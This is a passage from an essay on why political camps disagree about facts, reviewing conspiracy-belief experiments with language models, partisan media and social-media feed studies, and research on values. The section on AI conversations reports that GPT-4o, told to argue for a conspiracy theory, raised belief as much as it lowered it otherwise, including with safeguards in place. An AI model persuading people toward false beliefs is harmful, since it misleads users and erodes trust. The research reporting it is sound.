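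Martin kept her belief in the supernatural and later led other spiritual groups under the name Sister Thedra. People can abandon a specific prediction and keep the outlook that produced it, which may be a better comparison for politics than the original story. But the study is now almost worthless as evidence that a failed prediction makes believers more certain.

### Conversations with an AI model

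If any political beliefs are trapped, belief in conspiracy theories should be among them. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Pennycook and Rand published an experiment with 2,190 Americans who each described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. One group then discussed the theory in a three-round written conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model instructed to change their minds. A comparison group talked to the model about something unrelated.

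The conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. It appeared even among people who said the theory was important to how they saw themselves. A professional fact-checker checked a sample of 128 of the model's claims and judged 99.2% true and none false.

A 20% reduction would take someone who was 80% sure of a theory to 64%, or from odds of 4 to 1 in favour to about 1.8 to 1. A Bayesian would move that far after seeing evidence a little over twice as probable if the theory were false as if it were true. That is a large effect for one short conversation, but most believers still leaned towards their theory. The result counts against the idea that such people cannot learn from contrary evidence, but it does not show how much evidence it would take to persuade them.

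Previous corrections may have failed partly because they did not address each believer's own reasons. In a 2025 follow-up, *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues varied the model's instructions to see what made the conversations work. The effect survived most changes but disappeared when they told the model to persuade without facts and evidence. Esther Boissin and colleagues reported in the same year that the conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human, so a special trust in machines probably does not explain the effect.

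The same openness also makes people easier to mislead. In a 2026 paper, Costello and colleagues asked 2,724 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. When the researchers removed the model's safeguards and told it to argue for the theory, it raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. The model had similar effects with its safeguards in place. Instructing it to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting a theory, and a later conversation correcting the falsehoods reversed the increase in belief.

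These results fit explanations based on information better than those based on a general bias. Participants' views moved towards the argument they were given, whether it was good or bad. However, they had agreed to take part for pay and to keep reading replies from a patient, polite and well-informed opponent, a conversation few believers would choose in everyday life.

### Evidence that people might never meet

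The same limitation affects nearly every experiment of this kind, because the researchers decide what people read. When people choose for themselves, bias can also affect what they read. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge let participants select the sources of the arguments they read about gun control and affirmative action. People tended to pick arguments from their own side. They also argued harder against arguments they disliked, and those with the strongest opinions became more extreme. Guess and Coppock, who assigned the evidence, found no backlash even among people with extreme opinions. They note that outside experiments many people avoid political information by choosing entertainment instead of news.

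Differences in exposure could produce a wide gap even if everyone responded to the same evidence in the same way. Suppose two groups begin with 50% support for a claim, and any argument permanently moves any reader by two percentage points, which is about what would remain of a five-point effect. If one group meets ten more arguments for the claim than against it, and the other meets ten more against, they will end up at 70% and 30%. An experimenter who then gave both groups the same article would see them respond identically, and would learn nothing about how the 40-point gap arose.

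Corrections often don't reach the people who need them. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* attributes this partly to people avoiding information that contradicts them, which social media makes easier. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* cites research in which Twitter users ignored 73% of the corrections they received from other users. Nyhan reports that before the 2016 American election, fewer than half of the people who visited an untrustworthy website also visited a major fact-checking site. Only 3% of those who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

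## What changes when the information changes: field and natural experiments

If the two camps disagree partly because they choose different news, changing that news should change what they believe. To test this, researchers have changed people's usual news for weeks at a time, or looked for places where something unrelated to politics changed it. How much this can change people's beliefs depends partly on how one-sided their news was to begin with.

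### How many people have one-sided news

*Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* (Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2022) used records of what tens of thousands of Americans watched on television and read in desktop web browsers between 2016 and 2019. It counted a person's news diet as partisan if at least half of their news time in a month went to sources on one side. On television, it classed Fox News as right-leaning and MSNBC and CNN as left-leaning. In an average month, about 17% of Americans had a partisan television diet, split almost evenly between left and right, compared with about 4% online.

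These figures depend on the definitions. If CNN does not count as left-leaning and a diet has to be three-quarters partisan, the share with a one-sided television diet falls to 2.1% on the left and 6.5% on the right.

Most partisan diets are also temporary. Muise and colleagues found that about a quarter of the people who had one on television kept it for six months, compared with about one in twenty online. They estimate that lasting echo chambers on television include only about 4% of Americans. But the people in the most partisan television groups, who made up 21% of the population, accounted for 64% of all the minutes Americans spent watching television news. More than a quarter of people with postgraduate degrees had a partisan diet on television, mostly on the left, which may help explain why factual gaps are wider among educated people.

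The records leave out phones, radio, local news and social media. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) filled part of that gap with data on every active adult Facebook user in the United States in 2020. The median user got about half of their posts from friends, pages and groups on their own political side and 15% from the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from their own side. But only about 7% of what the median user saw was about politics, so most of the posts from like-minded sources were about something else.

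Partisan television reaches beyond committed partisans. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, found that roughly one in seven Americans watched more than eight hours of it a month, and that few viewers who shared a channel's politics also watched the other side's channels. They argue that some people start watching a partisan channel for reasons unrelated to politics, then keep watching out of habit although they only partly share its slant. Kim and Carlson (2026), in *Assessing Fox News Exposure Across Platforms*, found that about a quarter of Americans reported consuming any Fox News, about half of them in more than one way. Fox's YouTube channel contained more of the evening opinion programmes than its television schedule did, so people who watched clips online saw more partisan content.

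These figures make it hard to blame the whole factual gap on sealed-off audiences. In an average month, 8.4% of adults had a television diet dominated by Fox. Even if all of them were Republicans, they would be only about a fifth of the party's supporters, yet 90% of Republicans told Gallup in 2024 that crime was rising. The rest of that 90% probably got the idea from politicians, friends who watch Fox, or a general expectation that things go badly under the other party.

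### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

Broockman and Kalla also ran one of the most direct tests of whether partisan news shapes its audience's beliefs, published as *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025). They recruited registered voters who regularly watched Fox and almost never watched CNN. According to CJR (2022), a journalism magazine, 92% of these viewers called themselves Republicans, and they reported watching an average of 14 hours of Fox a week.

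In September 2020 the researchers randomly chose 304 of the 763 viewers and offered them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. The other 459 carried on as before. The paid viewers watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week and took regular quizzes to check that they were paying attention.

The switch changed factual beliefs. After a month, the viewers who had switched were 5 percentage points more likely than the others to believe that COVID-19 could have long-lasting effects, and 6 points more likely to believe that many other countries had controlled the virus better. They were 13 points less likely to agree that Black Lives Matter activists would shoot many more police officers if Joe Biden won. The switch also changed some opinions and priorities. Those who had switched were 7 points more likely to support voting by post, and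 11 points less likely to think the president should concentrate on violent protesters rather than the virus. But their views on climate change and race hardly changed, and Trump's supporters did not shift their support to Biden.

Broockman and Kalla think the main cause was what they call partisan coverage filtering. Picot describes this in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, an interview with the two researchers, as networks reporting information selectively, depending on whether it helps their side. That September, Fox covered violent protests heavily and said little about how badly the United States was handling the pandemic, while CNN did roughly the reverse. The viewers who switched also became less likely to believe that Fox would tell them if Trump did something wrong.

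These viewers were among the people in the country most likely to have trapped priors, yet watching about 23 hours of CNN changed what they believed to be true. Like participants in experiments on parallel updating, they moved towards the evidence they saw. But CNN is not a neutral source, so moving towards its coverage did not always mean moving towards the truth. Broockman and Kalla did not pay CNN viewers to watch Fox, so the experiment offers no direct evidence about the left. They also did not tell the paid viewers to stop watching Fox, and the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction notes that some recorded it to watch later. A complete switch might have had a larger effect.

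When the payments ended, the viewers went back to Fox, and two months later most of the differences in their beliefs had disappeared.

### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

Around the 2020 presidential election, Meta let academics change what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. Meta researchers worked on the project, but the lead academics had the final say over the analysis, and the company could not block publication.

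Nyhan and colleagues report an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users that ran from late September to late December. For a random half, Facebook moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups further down the feed. The share of posts from like-minded sources fell from 54% to 36%. Most of the posts that replaced them came from politically mixed sources, and the share from the other side rose only from 21% to 28%.

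The researchers then compared the two groups on eight measures, including dislike of the other party, extremity of opinion and belief in false claims, and found no measurable effect on any of them. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects bigger than 0.12 standard deviations. An effect of that size would move an average person only to about the 55th percentile.

This is only weak evidence that people's minds are closed to new information, because the change in political content was small. Users in the treated group saw about 51 fewer like-minded posts a day. If about 7% of those were political, they missed only three or four political ones a day, in the last weeks of a campaign that people also followed on television and talked about. They were also more likely than the other group to click on or react to the like-minded posts they did see, which suggests that their preferences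 partly offset the reduction.

Other teams on the project made different changes. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested replacing the usual feed, which an algorithm sorts by predicted interest, with one that showed the newest posts first. Andrew Guess also led an experiment that removed reshared posts (Princeton SPIA, 2023). *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) tested removing political advertisements.

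| Change | Users and duration | What people saw | Factual knowledge | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, three months | More political content and more from untrustworthy sources | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook, three months | Much less political news, including from untrustworthy sources | Lower knowledge of the news | No detectable effect |
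| No political advertisements | 36,906 on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, six weeks | No political advertisements | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

The second row shows that people who saw less political news knew less about current events, but the gap between the camps did not detectably change.

### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

Around the start of November 2020, Meta made 63 emergency changes, known as "break glass" measures, to Facebook's ordinary feed to make untrustworthy news less visible. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues pointed out that the chronological-feed study had compared its participants with people using this altered feed, and had not reported the changes. According to University College Dublin, where Grabowicz now works, the measures cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%. Meta reversed them in March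 2021.

The criticism clearly weakens one finding, that the newest-first feed contained more untrustworthy content than the feed it replaced. For about half the experiment, the replaced feed contained unusually little such content, so in a normal month the difference might have been smaller or reversed. The study is therefore poor evidence that Facebook's algorithm usually protects people from misinformation.

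The finding about attitudes is harder to judge. If the ordinary algorithm polarizes people by showing them misinformation, the emergency measures may have removed much of that effect from the comparison group, and the experiment would have missed it. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, an experiment from the same project published in July 2026, reports that cutting content from such sources by about 70% had no measurable effect on attitudes, which makes a missed effect less likely.

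One reason may be that most people see very little misinformation. In the experiment on like-minded sources, posts from repeat spreaders of misinformation made up 0.76% of what the comparison group saw, or about two a day. Exposure was highly concentrated among a few users, and an average effect is a poor guide to the effect on them. The like-minded experiment is also less open to the criticism about emergency measures, because they probably applied to both of its groups.

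### Leaving social media

Paying people to leave a platform is a stronger treatment than rearranging their feeds. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid a randomly chosen 27% of users $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before election day, and paid the rest $25 to deactivate them for one week.

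Leaving Facebook had almost no effect on how much people disliked the other party, how far apart they were on issues, or whether they thought the election legitimate. It also had no significant effect on an overall index of knowledge. But a secondary analysis suggested that people who left knew less general news and may also have been less likely to believe misinformation circulating online, probably because Facebook exposes people to both.

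The participants were unusual. Of the 10.6 million people invited to the Facebook part of the study, about 53,000 agreed to take part and to leave Facebook for the payments offered. People who depended on Facebook for company or political argument would be less likely to accept.

An earlier experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, did find that people who left Facebook for four weeks became less polarized on issues and knew less about the news. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes a similar experiment during the 2022 French presidential election, in which people also learned less news without Facebook. The loss of knowledge is therefore a more consistent result than the drop in polarization. If people learn things from Facebook that they forget or miss without it, their beliefs depend at least partly on the information they receive.

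Removing a platform can even increase polarization. In an experiment during the 2019 Argentine presidential debate, researchers either kept people off Twitter for a time or encouraged them to interact with the other side. Both changes made people with politically one-sided Twitter contacts more polarized and had little or no effect on the others. This parallels the theoretical finding that hearing more sources need not reduce disagreement.

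### Experiments on X

On X, formerly Twitter, researchers have found political effects that the 2020 studies did not. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited 4,965 active American users in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. They randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. They also knew which feed each person had used before, which for about three-quarters was the default algorithmic feed.

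Among the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved to the right on several current questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Among people who had been using the algorithmic feed, switching it off changed none of this. Neither switch affected party loyalty or dislike of the other party.

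The content of the feeds may explain why the effect ran only one way. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, while conservative posts appeared 20% more often and liberal posts 3% more often. People new to the algorithm began following conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use still follows the accounts it led them to.

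If the same is true of Facebook, the 2020 experiments could not have detected what its algorithm had already done. But each result in the X study has only modest statistical support, and the people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The effects also seemed concentrated among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure. If Democrats really did not move, the algorithm widened the gap between the camps. Bias could explain their resistance, but so could lower trust in conservative accounts or more information that contradicts them.

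Gauthier and colleagues mostly measured priorities and judgments, such as whether an investigation was acceptable, so their results bear more on interpretive polarization than on factual beliefs. The University of St.Gallen, where Roland Hodler works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift quickly, while political identities take much longer to change.

Changing what people see on X can also change how they feel about the other party. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published an experiment with about 1,250 users during the 2024 presidential campaign. For ten days, a browser extension moved posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms up or down people's feeds. People who saw fewer such posts felt warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt colder, by about two points on a 100-point scale. This is evidence that the type of content matters more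 than whether it comes from one's own side, though the experiment did not aim to change factual beliefs.

### The spread of Fox News

Experiments that last a few weeks cannot measure what happens when a new source of news becomes part of a town's daily life. Economists have studied this using the uneven spread of Fox News, which began broadcasting in October 1996. By 2000 it was available on cable in about a fifth of the more than 9,000 towns that Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan examined. Whether a town had the channel depended mostly on its cable company. After controlling for local characteristics, DellaVigna and Kaplan found that towns with and without Fox had voted in much the same way before it arrived.

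Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that received Fox News than in towns that did not. Many people in those towns never watched it, so the effect on viewers was larger. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News persuaded 3% to 28% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican. The range is wide because nobody knew exactly how many people were watching.

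Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu (2017) used channel numbers instead. People watch a channel more if its number is low, and the number a cable company gave Fox had little to do with local politics. Where a lower number led people to watch Fox for an extra two and a half minutes a week on average, the Republican vote share was about 0.3 percentage points higher.

That effect seems large for two and a half minutes, but the figure is an average across people whose viewing differed widely. One person in a hundred might have watched about four hours more a week while everyone else watched no more than before. If only those viewers were affected, nearly a third of them would have had to change their vote, far more than in any experiment lasting a few weeks. Either years of viewing have a much stronger effect than one month, or regular viewers also influence people who do not watch.

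Martin and Yurukoglu also built a model in which people choose channels that suit their views and the channels then shift those views further. It implied that without Fox the Republican share of the vote would have been about half a point lower in 2000 and about six points lower in 2008, which would have widened Barack Obama's 2008 margin of victory from seven points to about 20. The model assumes that the Republican Party would have run the same campaign without Fox, so its results are better evidence that Fox's influence grew than of the exact size of that influence.

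These studies have two weaknesses. Kim and Carlson point out that they measure whether Fox was available or easy to find, and assume that people watched it accordingly. They also measure votes rather than beliefs about facts. Fox might have won votes by changing what people thought was true, by changing which issues they cared about, or by getting existing conservatives to the polls.

### Two hosts and a pandemic

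The start of the COVID-19 pandemic provided a natural experiment on factual beliefs within a single network. Fox's two most popular opinion programmes ran one after the other in the evening. From early February 2020, Tucker Carlson warned his viewers that the virus was a serious threat, while Sean Hannity played it down until mid-March.

For *Opinions as Facts* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 Fox viewers aged 55 or over and asked when they had first changed their behaviour because of the coronavirus, for example by washing their hands more often or cancelling travel. Hannity's viewers had done so several days later than other Fox viewers, and Carlson's several days earlier.

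The researchers then compared counties. Places where Hannity is popular may differ from others in age, health or politics, so they predicted each county's audience for the two programmes from how popular Fox was there and how many people usually watched other channels at each hour of the evening. Those viewing habits depend on such things as when the sun sets, which has no obvious connection with opinions about a virus. An audience for Hannity one standard deviation larger relative to Carlson's was associated with roughly 30% more cases in mid-March and over 20% more deaths at the end of the month.

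There were still few cases and deaths at that time, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the difference in cases grew while the hosts disagreed and shrank after Hannity changed his message, as one would expect if the broadcasts caused it.

The two audiences watched the same network and mostly supported the same party. If partisan bias had determined how they saw the virus, they should have seen it the same way. They differed because the hosts they trusted told them different things, which fits the explanations based on source trust and the information environment. The result does not rule out bias, since viewers may have been quicker to believe either host than a scientist on CNN.

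### Why small and large effects can both be real

An opinion is easier to change when it rests on little evidence. In February 2020 hardly anyone knew much about the new virus, so a trusted host's opinion made up a large part of the evidence his viewers had. By October 2020 most Americans had heard about Donald Trump almost daily for five years. Under Bayes' rule, a few weeks of different posts should barely change their opinions of him, whether or not they are biased.

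A second reason concerns how effects accumulate. Suppose that each week of watching a channel raises a viewer's belief in a claim by 2 percentage points, and that half of the accumulated effect fades every week. The effect levels off at about 4 points, however many years she watches, and disappears within weeks if she stops. Suppose instead that a tenth of each week's effect never fades. The permanent part is less than one point after a month, too little for most experiments to detect, but about 10 points after a year. The Fox viewers' return to their earlier beliefs looks more like the first case, and the growing influence that Martin and Yurukoglu estimated looks more like the second. Political scientists who have tried to measure accumulation directly, by repeatedly exposing people to partisan media, concluded that they would need unrealistically large samples.

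The third reason is that an experiment on individuals leaves the rest of the country unchanged. Allcott and colleagues warn that closing Facebook to everyone could affect how people get information and what the news media cover, and that an experiment that pays some users to leave cannot measure this. A Fox viewer paid to watch CNN still lives among Fox viewers and votes for politicians who appear on Fox. In 2014 Joshua Clinton and Ted Enamorado reported that members of Congress became less supportive of President Bill Clinton after Fox began broadcasting in their districts, compared with similar members elsewhere. If a channel changes what politicians say, it also changes the elite cues that reach people who never watch it, and a trial that compares viewers with non-viewers will miss that effect.

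None of this proves that the long-term effects are large. It explains why a few weeks on Facebook can have an effect near zero even if decades of partisan television have a considerable one, and why neither effect can be inferred from the other.

### Choosing the old channel again

If beliefs follow the news people see, the question about bias becomes why they choose that news. Broockman told PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, that partisan media are powerful partly because their viewers do not want to watch the alternatives. The Fox viewers who stopped watching CNN as soon as they were no longer paid to may have shown confirmation bias more in choosing what to watch than in interpreting it.

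But people can prefer a channel without wanting their opinions confirmed. They may trust it more, enjoy its presenters or watch it out of habit. In an experiment in *Opinions as Facts*, people across the political spectrum chose opinion programmes over straight news even when they could earn substantial sums for learning facts. Some probably chose the opinion programmes because they mistakenly expected to learn more from them, not because they wanted to avoid the truth.

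These choices also limit how much partisan media can change people. When researchers account for what participants would normally watch, the effects of partisan news sometimes disappear. One experiment found the largest effects among people who preferred entertainment. A single exposure moved their opinions by up to nearly half the usual distance between the audiences of opposing partisan outlets. People who preferred partisan news also moved, but less. The people who are easiest to persuade are therefore often the ones who don't tune in, unless they end up watching by accident or out of habit.

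A preference for agreeable news can separate the camps only if agreeable news is available to each of them. In 2000, viewers in towns whose cable companies did not carry Fox News presumably had much the same tastes as viewers elsewhere, but they could not watch it, and their towns voted slightly less Republican than towns that had the channel.

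## Values and interpretation: evidence from surveys and cases

The Fox News studies show that people's beliefs partly depend on the news they receive. But the American political scientists Morgan Marietta and David Barker think people would disagree about facts even if they all received the same news. When they began studying these disagreements in 2013, they expected to find partisans repeating what party leaders and commentators told them. In Nieman Lab's *Fact-checking can't do much when people's "dueling facts" are driven by values* (2019), they explain that their surveys pointed to values instead.

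Between 2013 and 2017, Marietta and Barker asked representative samples of Americans about a dozen disputed questions, according to American University's *New Book Examines Landscape of Competing Facts in American Politics*. The subjects included climate change, the origins of sexuality, and the effects of immigration and the minimum wage. In *One Nation, Two Realities* (2019), they compared four possible influences on the answers: core values, party leadership, attachment to a social group, and partisan media. Values accounted for the answers more consistently than the other three.

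The best predictor of whether people thought racism was common and influential was how highly they ranked compassion against other public virtues, such as rugged individualism. This ranking was a stronger predictor than party, general ideology, media use or race.

In 2019 Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to believe the false claim that vaccines cause autism, so party could not explain who believed it. The people who cared most about whether others were behaving indecently or degrading something sacred were the most likely to think vaccines dangerous. The British Psychological Society describes independent evidence of this link from a survey of 1,007 American parents, in which vaccine-hesitant parents were twice as likely as others to place a high emphasis on purity.

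Ideology matters more on some subjects. Rutjens et al. (2017) note that conservatism and support for free markets reliably predict doubt that humans are warming the climate. Support for free markets is arguably a value too, so the distinction between values and ideology depends partly on how researchers label their questions.

On other subjects, people with different values agree. Concord Coalition's *Dueling Facts, Reinforcing Values* reports that in Marietta and Barker's latest survey, 85% of Americans accepted that large debts can harm the nation's economy. Liberals and conservatives disagree about how much governments should spend, but apparently not about this. People's values divide them over a factual question only if something connects the question to those values.

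Marietta and Barker also found that more educated people were more divided, and that their beliefs matched their values more closely. Education did not predict which version of the facts people accepted, according to a passage from their book quoted in Rourke's *The Problem(s) With Facts* (2019). Marietta and Barker conclude that education makes people better at fitting facts to values. But educated people may have absorbed more of their own side's arguments, which would produce the same pattern.

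### How a value can change a factual belief

A person's values can affect what she looks for, how sure she has to be before she acts, and what she means by a word, without causing her to misjudge any evidence. So a factual belief that depends on values need not be biased, though it looks biased because Bayes' rule has no term for values.

Marietta and Barker emphasise what people look for. They call their idea intuitive epistemology, and base it on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's list of moral foundations. Liberal Currents' *Surviving Polarization* quotes the questions they think people with each value tend to ask:

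| Value | Question the person tends to ask |
|---|---|
| Care | Are people being harmed? |
| Equality | Are people being discriminated against? |
| Proportionality | Are people cheating or taking more than they deserve? |
| Sanctity | Are people committing indecent acts? |
| Loyalty | Are people being disloyal to us? |
| Authority | Are people dishonouring traditions or proper authorities? |

Suppose two women both think there is a 40% chance that landlords in their city often turn away Black tenants. One cares most about discrimination and reads a careful study of it. The other cares most about cheating and reads about benefit fraud. The study finds widespread discrimination, a result six times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The first woman's confidence rises to 80%, while the second woman's stays at 40%. They now disagree by 40 points, although neither has made a mistake.

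However, if the study had found equally strong evidence that there was little discrimination, the first woman's confidence would have fallen to 10%. An unbiased search can move a belief either way, and people who search hardest should usually be the best informed. Marietta and Barker go further when they write that people who care about oppression look for it, "so they find it". A person who finds what she is looking for regardless of the evidence is biased. Attention also explains their vaccine example poorly, because parents who carefully searched reliable sources for a link with autism would have found none.

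Values can also determine how sure a person needs to be before she acts. Suppose two members of a city council think there is a 30% chance that a recent rise in burglaries is the start of a crime wave, and they must decide whether to hire more police. If they hire police and there is no crime wave, the false alarm costs F. If they do nothing and there is one, the missed danger costs M. When the probability of a crime wave is p, hiring has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and doing nothing has an expected cost of pM. Hiring is therefore better when

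p > F/(F + M)

The first councillor thinks missing a crime wave would be four times as bad as a false alarm, so her threshold for hiring is a probability of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Her colleague thinks the two mistakes would be equally bad, so his is 0.5. Although both put the probability of a crime wave at 0.3, she votes to hire and he votes against.

The councillors would also need different amounts of evidence to change their minds. If both had started at 10%, she would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.25, and he would have needed a ratio of 9.

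If a pollster asked the two councillors whether the city faced a crime wave and accepted only "yes" or "no", one might say "yes" and the other "no". If the pollster asked for a probability instead, both would give the same one. This may help to explain why partisan gaps shrink when researchers pay for correct answers. When a correct "yes" and a correct "no" earn the same payment, either mistake loses the same amount, so both councillors should say "no". Some of the reduction that researchers attribute to greater honesty could come from this change in incentives.

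A person with a sacred value refuses to trade it off against anything else. The cognitive scientist Steven Sloman argues in *Why we live in alternate political realities* that people simplify difficult policy questions by following such values and ignoring the consequences of their choices. In the councillors' formula, this is like making M infinitely large. The threshold falls to zero, so the slightest suspicion justifies action. Evidence may change how likely the person thinks the danger is, but it will not change what she does.

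People may also attach different meanings to the same word. Suppose two men agree that 5% of employers in their state deliberately reject Black applicants, and that another 25% unintentionally use hiring rules that put Black applicants at a disadvantage. If a pollster asks how many employers are racist, one man may say 30% because he values compassion and cares most about the harm to applicants, while the other may say 5% because he values individual responsibility and cares most about what employers intended. Part of Marietta and Barker's result on racism could therefore reflect disagreement about what the word means. The claim that vaccines cause autism leaves much less room for differences in meaning.

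In all these cases, people's values affect their answers without distorting how they weigh evidence. But people may also believe a claim simply because it suits their values, which is itself a bias. Marietta told the Concord Coalition that people ask themselves what they want to be true as well as what is true. In an interview with Webster (2019), *Morgan Marietta Researches "Dueling Fact Perceptions"*, he described people's skill at dismissing unwelcome evidence as confirmation bias and motivated reasoning, strengthened by a wish to conform to a group.

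Sloman's main example is of this kind. When a military helicopter collided with an American Airlines plane in January 2025, Donald Trump immediately blamed diversity programmes in the military. Investigators consider pilot error, weather, air traffic control and equipment before they name a cause. Sloman says most people make similar leaps all the time. Even if one mistake would do more harm than another, that would not make diversity programmes a more probable cause of a crash.

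A survey that finds a correlation between values and beliefs cannot show which of these processes produced it. To separate them, researchers would have to define the terms in a question, ask for probabilities rather than "yes" or "no", and give everyone the same evidence. A general bias probably accounts for some of the correlation. But values differ between the camps, and a single value can bear on many questions, so values, unlike a general bias, could explain which side believes what and why its beliefs cluster.

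### Do people take their values from their party?

Marietta and Barker argue that people follow their party mainly when they share its values, and that those values determine which factual claims its supporters accept. In a passage quoted by Liberal Currents, they write that polarized values are "enough to create dueling facts and enough to maintain them". If so, the factual disputes would persist even if party leaders and the media changed.

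The evidence for this is weak because the surveys measured values and beliefs at the same time. Suppose party leaders persuade their supporters to value compassion highly, and people who value compassion then conclude that racism is widespread. The belief would have originated with the party. But a statistical model that included both party and compassion would show an effect only for compassion, the immediate cause, because party would make no further difference among people who valued compassion equally.

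Other political scientists have tried to find out whether party loyalty or values come first by using repeated interviews with the same people. Paul Goren's *Party Identification and Core Political Values* (2005) used interviews with Americans in 1992, 1994 and 1996. People's party loyalties were more stable than their support for equal opportunity, limited government, traditional family values and moral tolerance. Party loyalty influenced later support for all of these except family values, while none of the four values influenced later party loyalty.

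In *Ideology Justifies Morality* (2019), Peter Hatemi, Charles Crabtree and Kevin Smith tested Haidt's moral foundations, the same values Marietta and Barker use. They found consistent evidence that political ideology predicted moral intuitions, rather than the intuitions determining the ideology. In 2009 experiments by Goren and two colleagues, a party label on a statement about values influenced the values people expressed.

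British evidence points the other way. In *Core Political Values and the Long-Term Shaping of Partisanship*, Geoffrey Evans and Anja Neundorf used interviews with the same people between 1991 and 2007. They measured views on equality and government intervention with several questions to reduce the effect of careless answers. These values were more stable than party loyalty and influenced later loyalty far more than loyalty influenced them.

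The disagreement may reflect a real difference between the countries, since party loyalty could be a stronger identity in the United States than in Britain. It may also reflect which values were studied or how well they were measured, because a badly measured attitude will look unstable. In any of these studies, something that influenced both values and loyalty, such as a change of job or neighbourhood, could make it look as if one had affected the other.

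On balance, American research gives little reason to treat values as independent of party. Even where values come before party, they change too slowly to explain sudden shifts in belief. Americans' misperceptions about COVID-19 became more partisan within months, and the partisan gap over crime reversed within two years. Values may help explain why such questions can divide the parties, but party leaders, the news or a change of president better explain the timing of those divisions.

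### Shared facts and rival interpretations

In Dan Williams's *Persuasion* essay, interpretive polarization includes disagreement about how much an event matters, what caused it and what larger story it belongs to.

The idea comes from *Public Opinion* (1922), in which the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that modern society is too large and complicated for anyone to know directly. Citizens depend on journalists, politicians and activists, who cannot pass on all the facts and so have to choose and simplify. People end up with a rough picture of the world, which Lippmann called the pseudo-environment, and mistake it for the world itself. He wrote that "we define first and then see," meaning that people also use this picture to decide what to notice next.

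Williams illustrates this with two deaths. On 25 May 2020 Derek Chauvin, a white police officer in Minneapolis, killed George Floyd, a Black man, by kneeling on his neck for nearly nine minutes. Floyd can be heard on video saying that he could not breathe.

On 3 December 2025 Vickrum Digwa, a Sikh man, stabbed Henry Nowak, an 18-year-old white student, in Southampton, England. Digwa and members of his family falsely told the police that Nowak had racially attacked him. Nowak told the officers that he had been stabbed and could not breathe. One officer replied, "I don't think you have, mate." The officers handcuffed Nowak and arrested him for assault as he lay dying. Digwa is serving a life sentence for murder. The officers' body-camera footage became public in June 2026.

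Liberals and progressives mostly saw Floyd's death as a symptom of wider racism, which they thought explained both Chauvin's conduct and the institutions that had allowed it. They believed the same thing would not have happened to a white man. Conservatives tended to focus on the details of the case, including Floyd's behaviour and criminal record. They doubted that racism was the cause, and pointed to white people whose killings by police had drawn far less public attention.

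In the Nowak case the camps switched positions. Many on the right saw Nowak's death as proof of "two-tier" justice, in which institutions treat white people more harshly than minorities. They thought officers trained to fear accusations of racism had taken a false accusation more seriously than a dying man, and that they would have acted differently if a white man had stabbed a Sikh. De Fossard (2026) wrote in *The Nowak Murder Makes British Police Dysfunction Impossible to Ignore* that two-tier justice was "being tested to the breaking point".

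Liberals mostly saw an isolated tragedy that the far right was using to stir up hatred. According to Michigan Public's *In Britain, video of a dying teen handcuffed by police sparks outrage* (2026), Keir Starmer, then the Labour prime minister, said he "felt sick" watching the footage and accused Reform UK's Nigel Farage of exploiting the death. In McDonald's *Police watchdog claims anti-racism efforts have not gone far enough* (2026), Abimbola Johnson, who chaired a board overseeing police plans on race, said that progress against racism in the police had been too slow and warned against misrepresenting the reforms as preferential treatment for minorities.

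American polls taken in the two weeks after Floyd's death show agreement on the facts but disagreement about their meaning. The first four rows of the table come from YouGov, and the last comes from a Washington Post–Schar School poll reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big majorities support protests over Floyd killing* (2020).

| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
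| Knew Floyd's name | 91% | 88% | 3 |
| Had seen the video | 76% | 70% | 6 |
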